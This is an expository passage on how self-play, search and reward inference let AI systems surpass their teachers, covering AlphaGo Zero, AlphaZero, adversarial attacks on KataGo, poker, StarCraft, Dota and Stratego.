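How well self-play works also depends on whether players can see the whole state of the game. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, self-play provably converges to a Nash equilibrium in games such as chess and Go, which have perfect information and where one side's gain is the other's loss. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player could do better by changing strategy alone. In poker and other games with hidden information, self-play may cycle instead, and the resulting policy can be easy to exploit. The proof for chess and Go applies to an idealised form of self-play, so a trained network can still have weaknesses that never showed up in games against its own copies.

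A common remedy is to keep old versions of the program and train against a mixture of them. A program that must beat the rock, paper and scissors players at once can't just switch to whatever defeats the latest one. Balduzzi and colleagues tested this on Colonel Blotto, where players divide limited forces among several battlefields, and on a related game. Both are strongly cyclic. Training against weighted mixtures of earlier agents did far better than plain self-play, and a version that encouraged agents to specialise did best.

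### Why a weak judge can train a strong player

Self-play provides opponents, but the system also needs a way to score its results. Often, the judge doesn't have to be as good as the player, because checking an answer is easier than producing it. Otherwise, scoring would be a serious obstacle. Anyone who knows the rules of chess can recognise checkmate, even if they could never force it against a strong opponent. Similarly, a hard sudoku may take an hour to solve but a minute to check.

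A system can learn from its rare successes if its answers can be checked reliably, even by a checker that can't solve the problem itself. If a policy solves a problem 2% of the time, 100 attempts will include at least one correct answer about 87% of the time. The check identifies that answer, and training makes the steps that produced it more likely.

For the same reason, self-play with language models has mostly been limited to mathematics and code. *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) notes that automatic checks give reliable rewards in these areas. In some of these systems, a single model both sets problems and solves them. Checking other kinds of work, such as a business strategy, may be nearly as hard as doing the work, or may take years. Training also rewards any answer that passes because of a mistake in the check.

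### Inferring the reward from demonstrations

Many tasks come with demonstrations but no convenient score. For these tasks, a system can infer from the demonstrations what people were trying to achieve, which is called inverse reinforcement learning, and then use reinforcement learning to do it better. If the first step only looks for a reward that makes the demonstrations look ideal, the system is again limited to the demonstrators' level. Methods that surpass the demonstrators therefore need extra information about which behaviour is better.

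T-REX, introduced in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019), gets this information from ranked recordings of demonstrations. A network assigns a reward to each situation, and training adjusts the network until better-ranked recordings have higher total rewards. If three recordings of a simulated robot running 10, 20 and 30 metres are ranked from worst to best, a reward for distance fits the ranking, and a policy that maximises that reward may run 40 metres. In tests on two simulated robots, one running and one hopping, T-REX's policies did significantly better than the demonstrations.

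However, several rewards can fit the same ranking. If the robot also swung its legs higher in the longer runs, a reward for high leg swings would fit just as well, and maximising it might produce a robot that kicks on the spot. More varied demonstrations help rule out such alternatives, but the inferred reward is always an extrapolation for behaviour outside their range.

Later work has made the extra information easier to collect. *TROFI* (2025) needs rankings for only part of a fixed set of recordings. It learns a reward from the ranked recordings and uses it to score the rest. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor use ratings such as "bad", "neutral" and "good", and match or beat earlier rating and comparison methods on simulated robots. D-REX, described in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026), needs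 no human rankings. It trains an imitator, adds increasing amounts of noise to its actions, and assumes that more noise means worse behaviour.

A demonstration can reveal the goal even if it fails at the task. In *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), the demonstrations were gestures that reached towards a goal without picking up or placing anything. A policy trained on the inferred rewards scored 0.82 on a measure of how close it came to the goal, compared with 0.90 for one trained on the true reward. Every imitation method scored zero or less, as one would expect, since the gestures contained no successful actions to copy.

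*When a Robot Is More Capable Than a Human* (Li, Jain and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest physical example. People controlled a robot arm with a joystick that moved it along one axis at a time, so their demonstrations were slow and jerky. The researchers trained a network to estimate, from the situation alone, how close the arm was to finishing the task, and rewarded increases in that estimate. Because the reward did not depend on which actions people had used, the arm was free to move along several axes at once. In situations that no demonstration covered, the method interpolated the estimates between familiar points along the arm's path. The real arm picked up an object in 12 seconds, while one trained to imitate the demonstrations took 100.

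That is a large gain, but the joystick had made the teachers slow. The experiment shows that a robot can outperform teachers slowed by their controls, which is easier than outperforming a person working by hand. The method also needs a clear end state from which to measure progress.

In *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations*, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2025) report that their learner averaged 5.33 times the demonstrator's score across six Atari games. The demonstrator was a program trained by PPO, and the learner saw only a tenth of one of the demonstrator's lives in each game. The learner was rewarded for resembling the demonstrator and for reaching unfamiliar situations. It still averaged 4.71 times the demonstrator's score without the reward for resemblance, but only 0.37 times without the reward for novelty. Most of the gain therefore came from exploration, and the researchers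 acknowledge that the gain depends partly on using games in which seeking novelty also earns points. The method's advantage over competing methods was smaller on simulated robots.

When a task has its own reward, an agent can use it to correct an expert's mistakes, which a reward inferred from the expert may reproduce. In *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning*, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) let an agent learn from both the environment's reward and recordings of an imperfect expert. The agent relies on the expert while that seems useful and on its own experience when it seems able to do better. It received up to 130% more reward than a standard DQN agent, which learns from the reward alone.

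## What did Go and chess show?

DeepMind trained the same neural network design to play Go both by copying human moves and by self-play. The self-play network was worse at predicting human moves but better at winning. This is the most direct test of the argument from any famous system, and self-play soon produced superhuman chess too. But the best Go programs also have a weakness that people can learn to exploit, and no defence that researchers had tested by 2024 fully fixed it.

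### From backgammon to AlphaGo

Self-play had its first big success in backgammon. TD-Gammon, which Gerald Tesauro described in 1994, learned the values of positions by playing against itself and reached master level. It used temporal-difference learning, which moves the estimated value of each position a little towards the estimate for the next position. If the estimate rises from 0.5 to 0.7 after a move, training raises the 0.5 slightly. Over many games, the final results come to influence the estimates for earlier positions, all the way back to the opening.

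The approach didn't carry over easily to Go. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid and capture stones by surrounding them, and the player who controls more of the board wins. A typical position has about 250 legal moves, compared with about 35 in chess. Two early programs that learned Go by temporal differences and self-play, NeuroGo and RLGO, reached only a weak amateur level, according to *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues.

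DeepMind's AlphaGo, published in 2016, started by imitating human players. In *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues trained a policy network on 30 million positions from an online Go server until it predicted the human move 57% of the time. They then improved a copy of this network by reinforcement learning. The copy played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, and its only reward was the result of each game.

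The improved network won more than 80% of its games against the one it had started from, a gap of at least 240 Elo points. The two networks had the same structure and neither used search, so the extra training explains the difference. The improved network also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program of the time, compared with 11% for the best earlier network trained only by imitation.

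The weaker network, which imitated human moves, was better than the stronger one at suggesting moves for AlphaGo's search to examine. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because people choose a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best one. For judging who was ahead, however, a value network trained on the stronger network's games worked better than one trained on the weaker network's games.

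Self-play also helped by supplying fresh data. When the researchers trained a value network on complete human games, it memorised the results, and its error was about twice as high on new games as on its training games. They fixed this by generating 30 million self-play games and training on one position from each.

AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in October 2015. A later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016. AlphaGo had first learned from human games, so these matches did not show whether it needed those games to play this well.

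### AlphaGo Zero's training loop

AlphaGo Zero, published in 2017, used no human games. Its one neural network starts from random settings and takes in a position s, including the recent moves. It has two outputs:

(p, v) = f_θ(s)

Here θ stands for all the network's adjustable numbers. The first output, p, gives a probability for each of the 361 points on the board and for passing. The second, v, estimates the result for the player to move, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. A v of 0.2 corresponds to a 60% chance of winning.

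Before each move, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search of 1,600 simulations. A simulation starts at the current position and follows the move with the highest Q + U, then does the same in the next position, until it reaches a position the search hasn't yet examined. Q is the average value found so far after that move. U is a bonus for moves that the network likes or that the search has rarely tried:

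U = c_puct × P × √(total visits) / (1 + N)

P is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of earlier simulations that included it, and c_puct is a constant that sets how much the search explores. The table shows an invented position after 100 simulations, with c_puct = 1.

| Move | P | N | Q | U | Q + U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 80 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| B | 0.30 | 18 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
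| C | 0.10 | 2 | −0.05 | 0.33 | 0.28 |

The next simulation follows C, even though the network gave it the lowest probability and its first results were poor. When the simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search averages that value into the Q of every move along the path. If more simulations through C reach good positions, its Q rises and the search visits it more often.

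Suppose the final counts are 400 visits for A, 160 for B and 1,040 for C. Dividing by 1,600 gives new probabilities, written π, of 25%, 10% and 65%. These are usually much better than the network's 60%, 30% and 10%, because the search also evaluated positions further down the tree. For the first 30 moves of a game, the program draws its move from π, which keeps the games varied. After that, it plays the most visited move. It also adds random noise to the network's probabilities at the start of each search, so that the search may try any move.

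When the game ends, the rules determine the winner, and every position in the game gets a label z. This is +1 if the player to move in that position went on to win and −1 otherwise. Training then adjusts θ to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the winner. If v was 0.2 and the player won, this term is 0.8² = 0.64. The second term is the cross-entropy between the search's probabilities and the network's, summed over all moves. In the example it is about 1.75, and it would fall to about 0.86 if the network matched π exactly. The last term, weighted by a very small c, discourages large values in θ so that the network doesn't memorise its games.

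The second term is the same objective that imitation learning uses, except that the demonstrator is the program's own search, which plays better than the network it relies on. As the network learns to match the search, the search also improves because it starts from better move suggestions and evaluations. Silver and colleagues describe this loop as an approximate form of policy iteration, in which search improves the policy and the results of finished games correct the value estimates.

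Approximate policy iteration can make a network worse as well as better, so the researchers tested each new network in 400 games against the best one so far. They used the new network to generate games only if it won more than 55% of the test games. An equally strong network would pass this test about 2% of the time.

The program did have some help from its researchers, who gave it the rules, a network design suited to a grid, and the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go board doesn't affect the game.

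### The same network trained on human games

AlphaGo Zero's first run lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games. After 36 hours, it passed AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. After 72 hours, it beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 in a match under the conditions used in Seoul. A program with a true win rate below 97% would have less than a 5% chance of winning all 100 games, so the gap was probably at least 600 Elo points.

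That match is weak evidence about the effect of human data, though, because the two programs differed in several ways. Silver and colleagues trained four network designs on the same set of self-play games. Using a residual network, a newer type, added more than 600 Elo points, and combining the policy and value networks into one added about 600 more. The network design clearly deserves a good share of the credit, although Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, a blog post for general readers, give most of it to the new algorithm.

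In a controlled comparison, the researchers trained a network with AlphaGo Zero's design for three days to predict human moves from an online Go server. It reached 60.4% accuracy on games it hadn't seen, better than any earlier published result. On a separate set of professional games, the human-trained network predicted 54.3% of the moves and the self-taught one 49.0%.

The human-trained player was stronger at first because the self-taught player began by playing at random. Within 24 hours of training, the self-taught player was beating the human-trained one. By the end of the run, the self-taught player was much stronger, even though it was worse at predicting human moves.

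The AlphaGo Zero paper also tested how well the human-trained and self-taught networks predicted the winners of professional games, but its account of the results is inconsistent. The human-trained network did better according to the main text, but the data tables list a lower error for the self-taught one, 0.177 against 0.207. This discrepancy doesn't affect the result on playing strength.

The comparison has limits. The server's games were by amateurs, so a network trained only on top professionals' games might have done better. The researchers also had to give game results very little weight when training the network on human games, to stop it from memorising the results. The self-taught player could generate new games for as long as training lasted, while the stock of human games was fixed. This is arguably part of what makes reinforcement learning useful, but it means the experiment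 compares two whole training methods, not just two sources of moves.

### How much of the strength came from search?

In a second run, DeepMind trained a network twice as deep on 29 million self-play games over 40 days. A tournament with five seconds per move then produced these ratings. A TPU is a chip that Google designed for neural networks.

| Program | Training | Hardware in play | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
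| AlphaGo Zero | Self-play only | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | Human games, then self-play | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Human games, then self-play | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan | Human games, then self-play | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network, no search | Self-play only | Not stated | 3,055 |

AlphaGo Master beat top professionals 60–0 in online games in January 2017. It used almost the same algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games and had some hand-designed inputs. AlphaGo Zero beat Master 89–11 in a slower match, close to the 87 wins in 100 that their ratings predict. The debate about starting from scratch includes whether human data held Master back or the programs differed for other reasons.

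The last row of the table shows how well the final network played without search. It played the move to which it gave the highest probability, and its rating fell by 2,130 points. It would still have scored about 37% against AlphaGo Fan, which had search and had beaten a professional 5–0, but only about 2% against AlphaGo Lee. So the network alone played at a high level, but AlphaGo Zero needed search during play to be superhuman.

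Search without a strong network was worse still. Crazy Stone, a leading search program from before AlphaGo, was rated about 1,900 on the same scale. The effects of the search and the network also can't be fully separated, because the network learned its moves from 40 days of search results.

As networks improve, they need less search to play at a superhuman level. KataGo, a free program that learns by a similar loop, is the strongest publicly available Go program. Tseng, McLean and colleagues estimate in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024) that a KataGo network from the end of 2023 was superhuman with 64 simulations per move. AlphaGo Zero used 1,600 for each move of its training games.

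### Chess, shogi and games without given rules

AlphaZero applied the same loop to Go, chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, used almost the same settings for all three games and trained a separate network for each. They dropped rotations and reflections, which don't apply to chess, and allowed for draws. They also kept updating a single network instead of testing each new one against the previous best.

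AlphaZero overtook Stockfish in chess after four hours of training, Elmo, a champion program, in shogi after less than two, and AlphaGo Lee in Go after eight. It then played 100 games against a strong program in each game, with one minute per move:

- In chess, it won 28 games against Stockfish, drew 72 and lost none.
- In shogi, it won 90 games against Elmo, drew 2 and lost 8.
- In Go, it won 60 games against the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero and lost 40.

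The chess score amounts to 64 points out of 100, a lead of about 100 Elo points. Stockfish ran on 64 processor threads and AlphaZero on four TPUs, so the match doesn't measure the learning method alone. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 70 million, which suggests that AlphaZero's learned judgement made up for searching far fewer positions. Chess programs with hand-written rules for judging positions had been superhuman for years. AlphaZero showed that a program could reach their level and go beyond it without anyone writing such rules.

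AlphaZero's search still needs the rules of the game to determine which position follows each move. MuZero, DeepMind's next program, instead learns a model that predicts the reward, the value and the likely good moves after a sequence of actions, and it searches through these predictions rather than real positions. It matched AlphaZero in chess, shogi and Go, and the same method worked on Atari games, where earlier search programs had no simple set of rules for looking ahead. MuZero still needed the actual games to score the results during training.

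### New moves, and what people learned from them

AlphaGo Zero's progress during training looked a little like a person's. After three hours, it tried greedily to capture stones, as beginners do. After 19 hours, its play showed the basics of territory and of keeping groups of stones safe. But it was late to learn ladders, long sequences of forced moves used to capture stones, which human beginners learn early.

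Go players study joseki, which are standard sequences of good moves in a corner. AlphaGo Zero discovered several known joseki on its own. After 47 hours it favoured one that is common in professional games, but it later switched to a variation that professionals hadn't known. This is a small example of skill discovery, which Abreu and colleagues left out of their account of how imitators surpass their teachers. No demonstrator could have supplied the new variation, and the program kept it because it led to wins.

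Professional players now train with programs of this kind. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, cite earlier studies in which players with access to AI made better and more novel moves. Other studies found that players converged on fewer patterns, and that professional openings changed rapidly after AlphaGo and then stabilized.

Cerioli and colleagues looked for a broader change in professional Go games from 1980 to 2026. They treated each position as a network of stone groups and contested areas, and used KataGo to estimate how strongly the fate of each depended on the others. From these estimates they calculated a single number, which they call strategic tension. When tension is high, one move can affect several parts of the board, so a player can't deal with each fight separately.

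Tension was fairly stable until 2007, rose after 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and has stayed above its old level. Since 2016, professionals have been close to Leela Zero, another self-taught program, on this measure. This similarity didn't come from copying the program's superficial habits, such as how far apart it places successive stones. But professionals still make more and more errors as a complicated middlegame goes on, while the programs' error rates stay low.

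The timing makes it hard to say how much of this the programs caused. Part of the rise came before AlphaGo, when the best programs played only at a strong amateur level and professionals had little to learn from them. Cerioli and colleagues note that this early rise coincided with progress in tree search, but changes in human training or competition could also explain it. The faster rise after 2016 and the change in openings are more consistent with an effect of AI.

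### Thirty years and 36 hours

Go programs took more than 30 years to get from beginner to superhuman level. According to *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020), the first program dates from 1968, programs had passed human beginners by 1987, and they reached superhuman level in 2017. The early dates are rough because Go programs of the 1980s rarely played in human tournaments and so had no reliable ratings. In chess, about 40 years passed between the first programs of the 1950s and 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion.

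AlphaGo Zero went from random play to surpassing AlphaGo Lee in 36 hours. That figure isn't directly comparable to the 30 years, which include inventing tree search, deep networks and the chips to run them. All of these existed before AlphaGo Zero's training began.

The number of hours also depends on how many machines run at once. If a game lasts about 200 moves, AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million games at 0.4 seconds a move would take one machine about 12 years, roughly half of that for the first 36 hours of training. AlphaZero passed AlphaGo Lee in eight hours, with 5,000 TPUs generating its games. The learning was slow when measured in games. By 36 hours AlphaGo Zero had played about 2.4 million, around 50 times as many as a person would play in 50 years at 1,000 games a year.

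The comparison shows that human level was not a natural stopping point for this method. AlphaGo Zero's rating rose smoothly through the range that separates beginners from champions, with no sign of a plateau near the level of the top human players. A system that imitated human players would be expected to level off somewhere in that range. In a field where researchers already have a working method, a reliable score and a simulator that takes little compute, a system might therefore spend very little time at roughly human level. The 36 hours don't help predict how long researchers will take to find such a method for a new problem.

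### How weak players beat superhuman programs

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) posed the most serious challenge to these results in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They trained programs solely to beat KataGo. These programs won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at settings where it played well above the level of the best humans, but the same programs lost to human amateurs.

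An adversary program learned by playing against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving on to stronger ones. It trained only on its own moves because the goal was to exploit KataGo, not to resemble it. During search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

The first adversary exploited a technicality by getting KataGo, playing without search, to pass too early and lose under the scoring rules used for computer Go. The researchers blocked this by restricting when KataGo could pass, then trained a second adversary, which exploited a real flaw in how KataGo evaluates positions. This adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds the ring. KataGo evaluates the ring as safe until it is too late to save it.

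More search gave KataGo only limited protection. The second adversary still won 72% of its games when KataGo ran 10 million simulations per move. Search examines positions further ahead, but it relies on the same network to evaluate them, and the network's evaluations are wrong.

The attack on KataGo also worked against other superhuman Go programs, and human experts learned to carry it out without a computer's help. Balduzzi and colleagues distinguish transitive games from cyclic ones, and these results form a cycle: the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the adversary. Many researchers had expected such cycles to become rare among very strong players.

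Self-play may have caused the problem. If both sides wrongly rate a ring of stones as safe, neither attacks it, so the games never produce the losses that would correct the error. The convergence proof for idealised self-play doesn't rule this out, because a real network trains on only a tiny fraction of the possible positions.

Whether KataGo still counts as superhuman depends on the opponent. It is far better than any person against opponents trying to play good Go, but it can lose to a much weaker player who knows the trick. A high rating measures average results against the usual opponents, and Wang and colleagues' experiment shows that this can reveal little about the worst case.

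### Attempts to remove the weakness

Tseng and colleagues tested three defences, and each worked against the known attacks but failed against newly trained ones. People can quickly learn to avoid the trap, so a superhuman program had seemed likely to learn this too.

As the simplest defence, KataGo's developer had already begun, in December 2022, to start a small share of its self-play games, at first 0.08%, from positions that contained the trap. The resulting networks defended well against the original adversary. Tseng and colleagues then trained new adversaries. One used a completely different trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and won 91% of its games against the December 2023 network at 512 simulations per move. Another used a larger ring and won 56% against the May 2024 network, even with 65,536 simulations per move.

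The researchers next ran nine rounds in which an adversary looked for an attack and KataGo then trained against it. By the end, KataGo usually beat all the earlier adversaries, but the last one still won 42% of games at 65,536 simulations. An adversary trained separately, with less than 5% of the defender's computation, won 81% at 512 simulations but only 4% at 4,096.

For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues changed the network. Most Go programs use convolutional networks, which combine information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and KataGo's developer had suggested that this might prevent them from judging large rings correctly. The team used self-play to train a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The program reached roughly the level of top professionals, but an adversary won 78% of games against it. Convolution is therefore not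 the main cause of the weakness, and self-play remains a likely cause.

Defending against any one fixed attack took little compute, so training against a large and varied enough set of attacks might eventually work. Tseng and colleagues also suggest training against a population of different opponents, as Balduzzi and colleagues did in Colonel Blotto. The newest KataGo network they tested dates from May 2024, so their results don't show how vulnerable the networks of 2026 are.

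### A person beats KataGo with a handicap

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo 2–1 in a match in which he received a two-stone handicap. The handicap was worth about 17 points of territory, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). Shin had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and couldn't calculate during his turns.

Shin Jin-seo lost the first game against KataGo badly and won the second by 4.5 points. In the third, he avoided fights, secured territory and won by 11.5 points, according to Seoul Shinmun's *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026). That strategy is ordinary, careful Go, quite different from the adversaries' trick.

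Now Finance's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) gives Shin a 99% chance of winning at the start of the last game. Estimates like this normally assume that both sides will play as well as the program. Shin had lost the first game with the same handicap, so 99% was too high for a human player.

Three games suggest that KataGo, with its thinking time restricted, is roughly two stones stronger than the best human player, though they are too few to measure the gap precisely. Two stones is a large margin among professionals, but smaller than some observers had expected after nearly a decade of superhuman Go programs.

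## Does the method work in games with hidden information?

The method works in games with hidden information, though success took longer than in Go. Programs that learned by self-play have beaten the best human players at poker, Stratego and Generals.io, where each player knows things the opponent doesn't. AlphaGo Zero's method had to be changed first, because in these games the best play may be random, and the value of a decision depends on what the opponent would have done with a different hand.

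### A small game of bluff

Suppose a poker pot holds 10 chips. Ann's hand is strong or weak with equal probability, and Bob has a middling hand that beats only the weak one. Ann can check, in which case the better hand takes the pot, or bet 10 chips. If she bets, Bob can fold and give up the pot, or call by matching her bet.

Ann should always bet a strong hand, so her only choice is how often to bluff with a weak one. If she never bluffs, Bob can fold to every bet, and she wins the 10-chip pot half the time, for an average of 5. If she always bluffs, Bob can call every time. She then wins 20 with a strong hand and loses 10 with a weak one, which also averages 5. But if she bluffs at random with half of her weak hands, she averages 7.5 whether Bob calls or folds. Chess and Go don't need this randomness, because a player who can see everything loses nothing by always choosing the best move.

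Bob's call has no fixed value either. Although he sees the same cards and the same bet each time, calling loses 10 chips on average if Ann never bluffs, breaks even if she bluffs with half her weak hands, and gains 5 if she bluffs with all of them. AlphaGo Zero could estimate a position's value from the board, but the value of Bob's call depends on how Ann would play hands she may not be holding.

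Simple self-play can cycle through the same strategies in this game. If Bob folds too much, Ann learns to bluff more. Bob then learns to call, Ann stops bluffing, and Bob goes back to folding. At the Nash equilibrium, Ann bluffs with half her weak hands and Bob calls half her bets, but two learners that keep reacting to each other may never settle there.

### Poker and regret

Among games with hidden information, the method first succeeded in poker. Libratus, by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University, beat four top professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em in 2017. Their next program, Pluribus, beat professionals at six-player tables in 2019. Both programs relied on a form of self-play called counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) and did not learn from human games.

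The regret for an action is how much more a player would have earned by always taking it:

R_T(a) = Σ_t [u_t(a) − u_t(π_t)]

Here u_t(a) is what action a would have earned in round t, u_t(π_t) is what the player's policy earned on average in that round, and the sum runs over the T rounds so far. In the next round, the player chooses each action with a probability proportional to its regret, counting negative regrets as zero. If Ann's regrets with a weak hand are 30 for bluffing and 10 for checking, she bluffs 75% of the time. CFR keeps a separate total of each action's regret for every situation a player can tell apart, and weights the regrets by how likely the deal and the opponent's play are to lead to that situation.

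In a two-player zero-sum game, if each player's regret per round shrinks towards zero, their average policies approach a Nash equilibrium. The latest policies may still be cycling, so the program has to use the average policy.

CFR is closely related to reinforcement learning. For a single decision, the policy gradient changes an action's logit by p(r − J), and r − J is that action's regret for one round. But classic CFR calculates the value of every action instead of trying one, and stores its results in a table instead of a neural network. Researchers usually classify it separately, as a method for solving games.

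The poker programs also searched during play, keeping track of how likely each player was to hold each possible hand. This is practical in Texas hold'em, which has 1,326 possible hands. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues point out in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) that such methods need more computation as the amount of hidden information grows. In Stratego, for example, a player can arrange the pieces in more than 10^33 ways.

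### StarCraft II and Dota 2

In 2019, two large projects took on real-time video games with partly hidden maps. StarCraft II players build bases and command armies, choosing from about 10^8 possible actions at any moment, according to *Learning to Play*.

DeepMind's AlphaStar started by imitating human games. Imitation alone brought it to gold, a middling league, according to *AI and Wargaming* (2020). Reinforcement learning then took it to Grandmaster, the top league, but only when training started from human games. AlphaStar didn't use search.

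DeepMind trained a league of agents to prevent cycling. *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021) describes three types: main agents, main exploiters that look for weaknesses in the main agents, and league exploiters that look for weaknesses in the whole league. The exploiters regularly restarted from the imitation-trained network, which kept their strategies varied. They did roughly what the adversary programs later did to KataGo, but they did it during training, when the main agents could still learn from losing. DeepMind's *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* reports that the league trained for 44 days with 32 TPUs per agent.

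*A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) reports that AlphaStar placed above 99.8% of ranked players. Rock Paper Shotgun put it in the top 0.15% of about 90,000 players in its region, which is around 135 people, and noted that it couldn't beat the very best. So AlphaStar became far better than the imitation-trained version it started from, but it wasn't superhuman.

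OpenAI Five played Dota 2, in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how five copies of one network controlled a team. The network played 80% of its training games against its latest version and the rest against older ones. It had no human games to copy, but people on the project who knew Dota 2 designed extra rewards for things like collecting resources, and hand-written scripts decided which items to buy.

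In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning Dota 2 world champions, 2–0. An equally strong team would win both games a quarter of the time, so the match alone is weak evidence that OpenAI Five was stronger. OpenAI then let the public play against it for four days, and it won 99.4% of 7,257 games. Excluding the 3,140 games that the human side abandoned, it won 99.0%. Twenty-nine teams beat it at least once. These results are good evidence that it was superhuman, but only at a restricted version of the game, with 17 of the 117 heroes and without some items.

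### Did the programs win by being faster?

In a real-time game, a program might win through fast, accurate clicking instead of better strategy. Critics said this was how an early version of AlphaStar beat top professionals in matches that DeepMind announced in January 2019. In *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, AI Impacts considers the criticism mostly correct but hard to test.

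Players' speed is usually measured in actions per minute. People typically make between 30 and 300, and professionals often spike above 500, according to *StarCraft II* (2017). But a pointless repeated click counts the same as a precise order in battle, and the measure doesn't capture mouse accuracy or the effort of moving the camera around the map.

For the Grandmaster version, DeepMind (2019) made AlphaStar use a camera view and set stricter limits on its actions. Vice reports the limits as 22 non-duplicate actions in any five seconds, or 264 a minute, and a delay of 110 milliseconds between seeing something and acting on it. Dario "TLO" Wünsch, a professional player, said that AlphaStar's control was excellent but didn't feel superhuman. He had helped DeepMind set the limits, so he wasn't a neutral judge. The limits make speed a less likely explanation for the later results, but they can't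 rule out an advantage in accuracy.

OpenAI Five reacted in 217 milliseconds on average, compared with about 250 for a typical person responding to something they see. It probably gained a bigger advantage from receiving all the visible information at every step, while a person has to click around the map to find it.

Generals.io limits everyone to one move per half-second turn, so no player can make more moves than another. The limit doesn't equalize how much thinking players can do each turn. The agent needed only about 32 milliseconds to choose a move on a laptop, and it could consider the whole visible board every turn without getting tired.

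### Stratego from DeepNash to Ataraxos

Speed matters much less in Stratego, a turn-based board game. Each side secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. Players learn what an enemy piece is only when it fights, and a game often lasts hundreds of moves.

DeepMind's DeepNash learned the game by self-play without human games or search. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with cycling by changing the reward. Each player pays a penalty for moving away from a reference policy:

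new reward = r − η log[π(a) / π_ref(a)] + the opponent's penalty

Here π(a) is the player's probability of taking action a, π_ref(a) is the reference policy's probability of taking it, and η sets the size of the penalty. The penalty makes learning settle at a single point instead of circling. That point becomes the new reference policy, and the process repeats.

Perolat and colleagues illustrate this with matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. At equilibrium, both players show heads half the time. They started with a reference policy of 99.9% heads for both players, and learning settled at 89.6% heads for one and 26.3% for the other. They proved that repeating the process leads to an equilibrium of the original game.

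In April 2022, DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on Gravon, a Stratego website, and came third in the site's rankings. Sokota and colleagues, who built a rival program, argue that this overstates its strength. Most strong players had left Gravon by then, and DeepNash's opponents didn't know they were playing a program, whose weaknesses they could have exploited repeatedly. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, losing to most of the highest-ranked players it faced. It seems to play at an expert level.

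Ataraxos, which Sokota and colleagues introduced in November 2025, went well beyond that. One network learned to arrange the pieces and another to move them. Both started from random settings and learned through self-play. Training penalised the networks for becoming too predictable. The researchers began with a strong penalty and large updates, then reduced both together. If they reduced the penalty too fast, the program improved quickly at first but lost the randomness it needed, which often made it easy to exploit.

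After this training, a separate belief network learned to guess the opponent's hidden pieces. It could learn from self-play games because the right answers were available there. During a match, Ataraxos chooses each move as follows:

1. The belief network generates a sample of likely arrangements of the hidden pieces.
2. For each candidate move, the program plays ahead from these arrangements and averages the move network's evaluations of the positions it reaches.
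3. It uses these averages to adjust its move probabilities, much as one more step of training would, and draws a move from the result.

Sampling avoids considering all 10^33 arrangements. Search added about 120 Elo points to Ataraxos's move network, far less than the 2,130 it added to AlphaGo Zero's. The two scales aren't directly comparable, partly because randomness compresses rating gaps in Stratego, but most of Ataraxos's strength seems to come from its network. When the researchers let the search depart freely from the network's move probabilities, the program became about 360 points worse than with no search, because the search exploited quirks of the network that other opponents don't share.

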